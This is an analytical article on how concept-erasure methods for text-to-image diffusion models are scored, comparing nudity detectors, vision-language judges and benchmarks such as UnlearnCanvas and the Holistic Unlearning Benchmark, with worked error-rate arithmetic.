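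After this transfer, NudeNet still flagged 48.10% of the images generated from Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts. The flagged images shown in the paper are of clothed people, with detections on bare skin such as the upper chest, midriff and shoulders. Farashah and colleagues then rescored all the images with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to rate images as safe or unsafe and assign each to one of nine categories. They counted an image as a failure if LlavaGuard rated it unsafe under a category for nudity or sexual content.

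| Prompt set | Model | NudeNet | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | FLUX.1-dev | 67.90% | 11.50% |
| MMA | with TEA | 12.20% | 0.30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | FLUX.1-dev | 72.15% | 46.84% |
| Ring-A-Bell | with TEA | 48.10% | 16.46% |
| P4D | FLUX.1-dev | 58.68% | 20.66% |
| P4D | with TEA | 13.22% | 0.83% |

The improvement over the unaltered model also looks larger when LlavaGuard scores the images. On MMA, the reduction is 82% with NudeNet and 97% with LlavaGuard. On Ring-A-Bell, it is 33% with NudeNet and 65% with LlavaGuard.

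The table doesn't show how many of NudeNet's findings were wrong, because Farashah and colleagues judged the false positives by eye and collected no human labels. If LlavaGuard were right about every image, NudeNet would have flagged at least 64% of FLUX.1-dev's clean MMA images before removal and at least 12% after. The rate could fall that far because people wear more clothes in the images generated after removal. But MMA prompts are designed to produce sexual images, so some of the disputed images may well show partial nudity that LlavaGuard doesn't flag.

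The second scoring, by LlavaGuard, also covers only the unaltered model and TEA. Another method, DES, scored 13.00% on MMA under NudeNet, close to TEA's 12.20%, so either method could have the better score under LlavaGuard.

### A stricter rule for recognisable anatomy

*VisualErase* uses a judge with a narrower definition of failure. An image fails only if female breasts or nipples, genitalia, an anus or bare buttocks are recognisable. Male chests, underwear, swimwear, and anatomy behind strong blur or a mosaic don't count.

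The rule combines three scores. LlavaGuard answers one question about whether such anatomy is recognisable and another about whether the picture as a whole is a nude composition. For each question, the margin $m$ is the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". The third score, $s$, is NudeNet's highest confidence for any of the listed parts. An image fails if

$$m_{\text{anatomy}}\ge 1.0,\quad m_{\text{composition}}\ge 1.64\quad\text{and}\quad\left(m_{\text{anatomy}}\ge 2.5\ \text{ or }\ s\ge 0.70\right)$$

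A firm "Yes" about anatomy is enough on its own, but a hesitant one counts only with a confident NudeNet finding. Requiring several signals to agree reduces false positives but increases misses, the opposite of the at-least-one rule. Suppose two judges each flag 5% of clean images and catch 80% of nude ones, and their errors are independent. If an image fails only when both flag it, the false-positive rate drops to 0.25% and recall to 64%.

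The paper's own check of the rule shows the same pattern. On 83 images with clear human labels, the rule gave 15 true positives, no false positives, 64 true negatives and 4 false negatives, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 78.9%. The test favors the rule because the researchers chose its thresholds using the same 83 labels. The test is also small, with only 19 nude images and 64 clean ones, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 57% to 91%, and the true false-positive rate could be as high as nearly 5%.

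In tests of VisualErase's own method under the attack UnlearnDiffAtk, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases at a threshold of 0.45, while the second judge's stricter rule found recognisable anatomy in none. Each case pools the image from the ordinary prompt with the output of the attack. The examples of false positives include censor-like blur, male torsos, covered people, armour and puppets. The stricter rule has 78.9% recall, so if three of the cases were nude by its definition, it would miss all three only about 1% of the time, assuming independent errors. Most of the 36 therefore probably don't meet that definition.

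The same rule also finds far less nudity in images from the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. On ordinary nudity prompts, 94.1% of its images fail under NudeNet, but only 35.6% fail under the rule. Correcting for images the rule misses raises that figure to only 45%. It is hard to believe that more than half of these images contain no nudity in the ordinary sense. The narrow definition probably explains part of the low figure, and the rule may miss more images than its small check suggests.

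VisualErase's rank depends on the judge. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, it ranks fourth by NudeNet's scores, at 30.5%, behind SalUn (13.4%), AdvUnlearn (23.2%) and STEREO (25.4%). With the stricter rule, VisualErase, SalUn and STEREO all score 0%, and AdvUnlearn scores 0.7%. The NudeNet comparison may be uneven, because the percentages for SalUn and AdvUnlearn are consistent with a set of 142 cases rather than 118.

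VisualErase resists TINA+, an attack that tries to recover the removed content without a text prompt, better than every other method under both judges. NudeNet flags 19.5% of cases for VisualErase and at least 73.7% for every other method. Under the stricter rule, the corresponding figures are 0% and at least 39.0%.

### How small errors add up

The at-least-one rule turns a small error rate for each body part into a much larger one for each image. If each of $C$ categories gives a false alarm in a share $f$ of clean images, and the errors are independent, the share of clean images with at least one false alarm is

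$$f_{\text{image}}=1-(1-f)^C$$

If NudeNet wrongly flagged 2% of clean images in each of six categories, it would flag 11% of clean images overall. With nine categories, it would flag 17%. Scoring by prompt adds more chances for error, so with six categories and three images per prompt, 30% of prompts would fail even if every image were clean.

The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since one strange texture could cause false detections in several categories at once. The share of clean images flagged could range from 2%, if all six categories erred on the same images, to 12%, if they always erred on different ones. The 11% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case.

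Because of these false alarms, a method that removed all nudity would still appear to fail on 11% of its images, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the removal was incomplete.

Element-level scores contain the same errors, but how large the errors look depends on the score. On 1,000 clean images with six categories, a 2% error rate produces 120 false detections. Accuracy over image-category pairs would be 98%, but the total number of body parts detected would be 120 instead of zero.

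False alarms can also favor methods that damage the picture. Suppose two methods both remove all nudity, but one keeps a clothed person in every image while the other replaces half of the people with landscapes. If NudeNet wrongly flags 11% of the clothed people and none of the landscapes, the measured failure rate is 11% for the first method and 5.5% for the second.

### Why the audit found so few false positives

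In the 2025 audit, NudeNet flagged fewer than 1% of benign images. The studies report different settings in several places, or omit them.

| Study | Clean or disputed images | Categories | Threshold | NudeNet version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 audit | Benign photographs, and simple generated scenes | Six | Not given | Probably 3 |
| Farashah and colleagues | Clothed people from adversarial prompts | Not given | 0.6, or 0.45 for MMA | Not given |
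| *VisualErase* | Blurred, covered or abstract figures, and objects | Not given | 0.45 | Not given |

The best-supported explanation is the difference in clean images. *VisualErase* reports NudeNet scores for the same altered generator, at the same threshold, on several kinds of prompt. NudeNet flagged 1.7% of outputs on ordinary nudity prompts. Under the attacks, it flagged none for CCE, 3.3% for MMA, 26.3% for P4D and 30.5% for UnlearnDiffAtk. The stricter rule found almost no nudity in any of these sets, so if that rule is right, NudeNet's false-positive rate ranges from zero to about 30% depending on the prompts. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk cases pool several outputs, which creates more chances for a false positive.

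NudeNet also disagreed with the expert labels in Chen and colleagues' 2025 assessment of NSFW erasure. It made 1,459 errors on their images, and its accuracy was 81.8%, lower than the 84.0% a program would have scored by flagging nothing.

If NudeNet caught 57% of the nude images, as it did on the audit's generated set, about 553 of those errors were misses and 906 were false alarms. It would then have flagged about 13% of the clean images, compared with 0.24% in the audit. Both image sets came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a difference between generators can't explain the gap. The audit's benign images were simple scenes whose prompts contained no word for nudity, which probably made them unusually easy to classify as clean.

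Some of the apparent false positives may come from the choice of categories rather than from detector errors. NudeNet has a category for exposed bellies, so if Farashah and colleagues counted it as nudity, NudeNet could correctly detect a bare midriff and the image would still be wrongly scored as nude. Male torsos raise a similar problem, because the stricter rule in *VisualErase* doesn't count them but the audit's six categories include male breasts.

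A low threshold should also produce more false alarms, and NudeNet and LlavaGuard differ most on MMA, where Farashah and colleagues used a threshold of 0.45. However, NudeNet also flagged nearly three times as many P4D images as LlavaGuard at a threshold of 0.6. None of these studies scored the same clean images at several thresholds or with both versions of NudeNet, so the effects of those settings remain untested.

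Farashah and colleagues suggest that FLUX.1-dev's higher resolution and realistic skin may trigger NudeNet detections more often. They don't test this. Scoring the same images again at a lower resolution would be an easy first step.

### Four labels instead of two

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* compares rankings across many methods. Its own method, EBSG, works during image generation, finding regions that match examples of unwanted content and steering them toward a safe alternative. Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, gives the finished image one of four labels. "Not relevant" means no person is present, "Safe" means the person is fully covered, "Partial" covers limited exposure, and "Full" means clear and explicit nudity. The paper's safety rate is the share of images that Qwen3-VL labels safe or partial.

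The researchers also scored the same images with NudeNet at a threshold of 0.8. The table shows results for the 151 adversarial prompts in P4DN. SAFREE moves the prompt's encoding away from unwanted concepts, and SGF adds further steering during generation.

| Method | NudeNet flags | "Full" | No person | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 88.7% | 74.2% | 0.7% | 25.2% |
| RECE | 13.9% | 1.3% | 28.5% | 70.2% |
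| SAFREE | 29.1% | 21.2% | 7.9% | 70.9% |
| SAFREE with SGF | 6.0% | 25.8% | 4.0% | 70.2% |
| EBSG | 9.3% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 97.4% |

SAFREE with SGF ranks first on all four sets of nudity prompts when NudeNet scores the images, and EBSG ranks between second and fourth. EBSG ranks first on all four sets by the safety rate.

The rankings differ only partly because of nudity, since the safety rate combines forgetting with a limited test of whether the generator still produces people. RECE has fewer "Full" images than EBSG on P4DN, but its safety rate is 27 points lower because many of its images contain no person. On Ring-A-Bell, RECE has no "Full" images, but its safety rate is only 54.4% because 45.6% of its images show nobody. A tester who cares only about blocking nudity would prefer RECE there.

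For SAFREE with SGF, NudeNet flags fewer images than the second judge, the reverse of the pattern in the other two papers. NudeNet flags 9 of the 151 P4DN images, while Qwen3-VL labels 39 of the 151 "Full". NudeNet's high threshold of 0.8 may account for some of the difference.

### Agreement with people

To check Qwen3-VL, the researchers collected 1,662 labels from 20 volunteers on 400 images covering eight kinds of content. They kept the 328 images with at least three votes and used the majority label for each. Qwen3-VL's label matched the majority label for 62.2% of these images. Merging "Safe" and "Partial" into one label, as in the safety rate, raised agreement to 82.6%.

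Qwen3-VL did better on sexual content, with 93.0% agreement after the merge (40 of 43 images), though 43 images are too few for a precise figure. Across all eight kinds of content, it caught 32 of the 34 images that people labeled "Full", but it gave that label to 85 images in all, so its precision was only 37.6%. Its "Full" rates may therefore be far too high for some concepts, although the agreement on sexual images suggests that nudity is not the worst case.

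The volunteers labeled images from the base model, SAFREE and EBSG, but not from SAFREE with SGF, where the two judges disagree most. The study also didn't compare NudeNet with the human labels, so it supports using Qwen3-VL as a judge but doesn't show that Qwen3-VL is more accurate than NudeNet.

### When one detector guides removal and scores it

If a removal method uses a detector to steer its images, a low score from that detector is weaker evidence of success. The method may have removed the nudity, or it may have learned to produce nudity that the detector misses. An independent judge can help show which happened.

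*Example-Based Spatial Guidance* describes the extra steering that SGF adds to SAFREE as "NudeNet-routed", which suggests that NudeNet helps decide how to apply it. On P4DN, adding SGF cuts the number of images that NudeNet flags from 44 to 9, but the number that Qwen3-VL labels "Full" rises from 32 to 39. The rise of seven images could be chance, but the Qwen3-VL results don't show the large improvement seen in the NudeNet results.

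That isn't enough to prove that SGF exploits NudeNet's blind spots. On the other three prompt sets, adding SGF lowers both scores, though NudeNet's always drops more. The paper describes another addition, Safe Denoiser, as NudeNet-routed too, but adding it to SAFREE makes NudeNet flag more images on all four sets.

Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, use a detector more directly. Their method, VESFlow, works on generators that move from random noise to a finished image in a few steps, following a direction called the velocity. At each step, it predicts the finished image $\bar{x}$ and uses a safety detector to estimate the probability $g(\bar{x})$ that the image is unsafe. It then adds a correction to the velocity:

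$$\Delta v=\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\nabla g(\bar{x})}{1-g(\bar{x})}$$

Here $t$ runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image, and $\nabla g$ is the direction of change to the image that would raise the unsafe score fastest. The velocity points from the image back toward the noise, so adding this term moves the finished image toward a lower unsafe score. The term is strongest early in the process and when the detector gives the image a high unsafe score.

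Choi and Yoon report NudeNet attack success rates of 15.2% on Ring-A-Bell and 7.5% on MMA for a four-step generator. If NudeNet was also the guiding detector that supplied $g$, these results would be circular, because the method would have directly optimised the score used to evaluate it. Adding clothing lowers that score, but so could any small change that confuses the detector. Choi and Yoon say the method still works with other guiding detectors and evaluators, which is the right kind of check.

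A weaker form of circularity arises when a paper uses the same judge to filter its training data and to score its results. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* trains on pairs of nude and clothed images, and keeps a nude image only if ImageGuard detects nudity in it. The paper also scores removal methods with ImageGuard, as in the earlier comparison of ESD and RECE. Any kind of nudity that ImageGuard tends to miss will be rare in the training data and uncounted in the scores.

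*VisualErase* also uses NudeNet both to mark where to paint clothing on its training images and as one of the three scores in its stricter rule. This overlap seems a smaller problem, since the trained model scores much worse under NudeNet than under the stricter rule.

### The case against the new judges

A vision-language judge may give a lower failure rate because its criteria allow more nudity, not because it is more accurate. Qwen3-VL's instructions list a topless person wearing bottoms under "Partial", which the safety rate counts as a success. They also list fully exposed breasts under "Full", so a picture of a topless woman in bottoms fits both labels, and another instruction is to choose the safer label in ambiguous cases. NudeNet would count the woman as nude if it detected her breasts.

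The definitions can also suit the method a paper proposes. VisualErase sometimes blurs anatomy instead of adding clothes, and its judge counts strong blur as a success. EBSG steers nude figures toward clothed ones, and its safety rate rewards images that contain a clothed person. Both goals are defensible, but a tester who wanted natural-looking pictures would object to the blur, and a tester who only wanted to avoid nudity wouldn't care whether a person was present.

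A judge's refusal to score some images is another possible source of error. In *VisualErase*, the researchers tried to edit a celebrity photograph with a commercial image service, which rejected two requests under its safety rules. They didn't upload nude images, and the requests were for editing, not scoring. But a judge that runs on a commercial service could also reject explicit images, and its failures would then be concentrated among the images that matter most. Researchers can run LlavaGuard and Qwen3-VL themselves, which avoids the service's filters. The stricter rule in *VisualErase* also compares the model's internal scores for "Yes" and "No", so it gets a result whatever the model would have written.

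A judge may also fail to separate images that people would rank differently. On 672 pairs of images from MJ-Bench, a test of automatic judges, Qwen3-VL picked the safer image in 94.7% of the pairs it did not rate as ties. Its accuracy was 41.8% when ties counted as errors, which implies that it rated about 56% of the pairs as ties.

The new judges also give less information about what remains in an image. LlavaGuard returns a rating and a single category, so if it classifies a nude and violent picture as violence, the nudity isn't counted. Qwen3-VL's four labels distinguish a swimsuit from full nudity, but they don't give locations or specify whether breasts, buttocks or genitals are visible. A researcher could get an element-level score by asking a separate question for each body part. But if one "yes" were enough to fail the image, the judge's false positives would add up across the questions,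 just as NudeNet's do across its categories.

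## Objects, styles and benchmarks that cover many concepts

Nudity is an unusual target for removal because it has parts that can be counted. Liu and colleagues call targets that fill the picture "global", such as styles, photo filters and blue skies, and those that don't "local", such as nudity, churches and celebrities. A global style is either present in an image or absent, so it has no parts to count.

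The scores are still nearly the same for a single object, even though it takes up only part of the picture. If the list has one category and each positive image shows it once, element recall, the at-least-one score and the all-found score all equal the share of positive images in which the detector finds the object.

Image-level and element-level accuracy also differ when an image has several instances of the object. If removal leaves one of three parachutes, the box count falls but the image still counts as a failure.

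Image-level and element-level accuracy also differ when the concept has several parts, and in that case the at-least-one rule may be wrong. Exposed genitals alone make a picture nude, but a cartoon character in red shorts is Mickey Mouse only if it also has the ears and probably the white gloves. For a character, the tester has to decide how many features make a match.

### Churches and parachutes in the 2025 audit

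Liu and colleagues also tested ResNet-50, an image classifier that removal papers use to check for objects. It learned its categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested it on images of churches and parachutes from ImageNet, LAION and Stable Diffusion, and each set included an equal number of images without the object.

| Object | Source | Images with the object | Recall | Missed |
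|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | ImageNet | 100 | 74.0% | 26 |
| Church | LAION | 1,000 | 56.2% | 438 |
| Church | Stable Diffusion | 1,000 | 75.8% | 242 |
| Parachute | ImageNet | 50 | 98.0% | 1 |
| Parachute | LAION | 1,000 | 83.5% | 165 |
| Parachute | Stable Diffusion | 1,000 | 70.2% | 298 |

Precision was 100% in every row except the last, where it was 99.86%. That corresponds to one false alarm in 4,150 images without the object.

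ResNet-50's recall on LAION churches is almost the same as NudeNet's recall on generated nudes in the audit's first test, even though churches aren't divided into a list of elements. So a detector can miss over 40% of positive images even when there are no parts to combine. NudeNet's misses may have a different cause, but a low image-level score doesn't have to come from how a test handles body parts.

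The missed churches were probably visible. Liu and colleagues ran CLIP on the same sets to test whether each image was closer to "church" or "bird", and it recognized 99.9% of the LAION churches and 99.1% of the generated ones. That is much easier than ResNet-50's task of choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes, which include monasteries, castles and bell cotes. If the audit accepted only the classifier's first guess, a church labelled "monastery" counted as a miss.

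When images come from an altered generator, a test that has CLIP choose between dissimilar labels, such as "church" and "bird", can count successful removals as failures. If a removal method replaces churches with castles, CLIP may well score the castles as closer to "church" than to "bird".

The results also don't support a general rule that generated images are harder to classify. ResNet-50 did 13 points worse on generated parachutes than on parachutes from LAION, but 20 points better on generated churches. With 1,000 images per set, both gaps are too large to be due to chance.

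Liu and colleagues built a classifier, MultClf, that detected 99.4% of the generated churches. Using it, they found that most removal methods had difficulty removing churches but removed parachutes well. ResNet-50 would have missed about a quarter of the remaining churches if its recall had stayed the same after removal.

### Van Gogh's style

For styles, papers often use a classifier trained on WikiArt, a collection of paintings. In the audit, it recognised Van Gogh's style well in WikiArt images but did poorly on LAION and generated images on every measure except precision. It again produced few false alarms but many misses, this time for a concept that covers the whole image. Liu and colleagues suggest that the classifier overfitted to its training paintings, or that the other images were too different from them.

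CLIP produced both misses and false alarms when choosing between "with Van Gogh style" and "without Van Gogh style". Readers can calculate the false-alarm column from the published accuracy and recall.

| Source | Van Gogh images caught | Other images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WikiArt | 60.1% | 27% |
| LAION | 67.0% | 27% |
| Stable Diffusion | 78.8% | 5% |

CLIP did best on generated images, perhaps because the two groups being compared were easier to tell apart. The WikiArt test compares Van Gogh's paintings with those of other painters. The generated test compares images from prompts such as "a Van Gogh style picture of a sunflower in a vase" with images from the same prompts without the style, and many of these unstyled images may look like photographs.

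This matters for removal because Liu and colleagues accept a different artistic style as a correct result. If a method replaces Van Gogh's style with Monet's, CLIP's false-positive rate is probably closer to the 27% measured on WikiArt than to the 5% measured on generated images.

### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, test seven removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They use 33 concepts, made up of ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon or game characters, and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). They leave out general objects such as cars because they think few people would want to remove them.

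Their main measure of forgetting is the target proportion, the share of generated images that contain the concept. A language model lists attributes of the concept, such as clothing or surroundings, and then writes prompts that combine up to three of them. This gives about 10,000 prompts per concept.

The detector depends on the concept:

- For celebrities, they use a face classifier with a reported accuracy of 98%.
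- For unsafe content, they use Q16, one of the tools in the 2025 audit.
- For styles and characters, they use a vision-language judge. It sees three images that the original model made from the same prompt, then decides whether the new image shows the same concept.

The judge's instructions are stricter than an at-least-one rule. The judge may answer "yes" only if the image matches most of the features it found in the reference images, and it must answer "idk" for a partial resemblance. In one example, a figure with a large red head and a green body gets a "no" for Mario. Probably only "yes" answers count toward the target proportion. If so, a character that keeps one or two identifying features counts as removed.

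Moon and colleagues argue for using many prompts, since people can describe a concept in many ways, but they don't argue for counting images instead of elements. Still, the share of images that show a concept is almost the only measure that works for such a wide range of concepts, because a style like Monet's has no parts that can be counted.

Three of the benchmark's measures use the same share with different prompts. The table shows the results for nudity.

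| Model | Ordinary prompts | Translated prompts | Attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51.5% | 30.1% | 62.3% |
| Receler | 16.3% | 6.4% | 20.6% |
| ESD | 22.2% | 12.8% | 21.7% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 22.5% | 5.4% | 27.6% |
| MACE | 39.9% | 31.0% | 22.1% |
| UCE | 51.4% | 27.4% | 62.9% |

Receler does best on ordinary prompts, and UCE has no visible effect. With 10,000 images, each figure in the first column has a margin of error of at most 1 point, so Receler's lead is real, while ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion are tied.

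Oddly, MACE fails more often on ordinary prompts than on attack prompts, and it does no better than the unaltered model on prompts translated into five other European languages. A method that mainly blocks certain English words would produce this pattern, because the attack builds prompts that lie close to the target word. Moon and colleagues don't test that explanation.

### Why ESD and MACE change places

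MACE ranks ahead of ESD by body-part total in its own I2P results, but well behind ESD for nudity in this benchmark. Two other comparisons suggest that the change from counting body parts to counting images does not explain the difference.

| Source | Prompts | Detector | Unit | ESD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MACE* | I2P | NudeNet | Body parts | 123 (ESD-u) | 111 |
| Lee and colleagues | I2P | NudeNet | Images | 3.78% | 1.19% |
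| Moon and colleagues | I2P | Q16 | Images | 18.9% | 27.4% |
| Moon and colleagues | Their nudity prompts | Q16 | Images | 22.2% | 39.9% |

MACE is still ahead in the second row, where the score counts images, so the unit alone doesn't reverse the order. ESD is ahead in the third row, where the prompts come from I2P, so the new prompts alone don't explain the reversal either.

The detector is a more likely cause. Q16 detects inappropriate content in general, so a method that removes nudity but leaves blood or distorted bodies could still score badly. If its recall on generated nudes were the same as in the audit, a model that produced only nudes would score about 6%, far below the 51.5% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Either Q16 was much more sensitive in this benchmark, or it flagged many of the images for something other than nudity.

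Training also differs. Moon and colleagues remove nudity, violence and disturbing content from a single model, and they train MACE on a second list of words as well as its original one. This may have weakened MACE.

The reported results for UCE differ even more. On I2P, Lee and colleagues report that it cuts the share of nude images from 17.80% to 0.89%. Moon and colleagues find unsafe content in 35.6% of its I2P images, slightly more than the 33.9% for the unaltered model.

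### UnlearnCanvas

Zhang, Fan and colleagues, in *UnlearnCanvas*, criticise I2P because it has no labelled data or objective criteria to separate safe images from unsafe ones. I2P also can't test the removal of styles or objects. They instead propose a set of labelled pictures covering 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object, which gives 1,200 combinations. They use these pictures to fine-tune both the generator and the classifiers that grade it.

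Every picture has one style and one object, so each classifier gives one verdict per image. Lee and colleagues use three scores from the benchmark:

- Unlearning accuracy is the share of prompts for the removed concept whose images the classifier does not assign to that concept.
- In-domain retention accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly when the prompts ask for other concepts of the same kind. If the removed concept is Fauvism, these are the other 59 styles.
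- Cross-domain retention accuracy is the same share for the other kind of concept, which in this case means the 20 objects.

Unlearning accuracy is one minus an image-level failure rate, so an image that still shows the removed concept counts as a success if the classifier misses it. If a classifier missed 30% of parachutes, as ResNet-50 did on generated images, an unaltered image generator would score 30% unlearning accuracy on parachutes. Training the classifiers on labelled images of the same kind should reduce these errors.

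A ruined image also counts as forgotten. If a model produced only noise and the classifier picked among the 60 styles at random, unlearning accuracy would be about 98%. The failure would show in the retention scores, which would be about 2% for other styles and 5% for objects. This is an advantage over a nudity test that counts a blank picture as a success.

| Method | Style: unlearning | Style: in-domain retention | Object: unlearning | Object: in-domain retention |
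|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| MACE | 54.7% | 89.9% | 67.7% | 98.5% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 86.9% | 96.4% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 94.3% | 39.4% |

Lee and colleagues' figures show that ESD and UCE remove almost everything they target but also damage many other concepts. MACE keeps most other styles intact, but the target style is still recognisable in nearly half of its images.

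Lee and colleagues also average the three accuracies, which makes weak methods look better than they are. An unaltered model would score close to 0% for unlearning and, if the classifiers were perfect, 100% on both retention scores, for an average of 67%. Concept ablation, which retrains the model to treat a concept as a broader one, averages 72.9% on objects. This is only about 6 points higher, and the method removes the object on fewer than half of the prompts.

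### What one measure across concepts can compare

Using the same image-level measure for different types of concept shows where a method works. In Moon and colleagues' results, UCE leaves the target in 0.1% of images for celebrities, 3.4% for characters, 36.3% for styles and 60.3% for unsafe content. UCE is therefore a reasonable choice for removing a celebrity's face, but not for removing nudity. A body-part total could not support this comparison because it has no equivalent for a painting style.

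The unaltered model also has similar target proportions in all four groups, from 62.8% to 68.3%, which makes the raw figures easier to compare. But an average across groups depends on how much weight each group gets. UCE ranks sixth of the seven methods on average despite having the best score for celebrities.

Moon and colleagues count separate elements when they measure what a method preserves. For a prompt about the video-game character Sonic with sunglasses, a rock, a lake and a fish, a language model writes a question about each of the four other elements, and a vision-language model checks whether the image shows them. The score is the share of "yes" answers. In the same benchmark, the removed concept therefore gets one judgment and the rest of the picture gets several, which makes sense because an image can keep some of the prompt's details and lose others.

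Detectors that use the same unit aren't necessarily equally reliable. Moon and colleagues tested their main vision-language judge on five Disney characters and five art movements. It detected the characters 83.2% of the time and the styles 82.5% of the time, with false-positive rates of 1.5% and 4.7%. Only one of those characters, Mickey Mouse, is among the benchmark's targets, and none of the styles is an individual artist's.

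Moon and colleagues accept that such scores may be wrong in absolute terms but expect them to capture relative differences between methods. That is plausible for large gaps, such as the one between UCE's 36.3% and Receler's 3.8% for styles, but less so near zero. Receler's score is below the judge's measured false-positive rate for styles, so the benchmark can't show whether a method that scored 2% would be any better.
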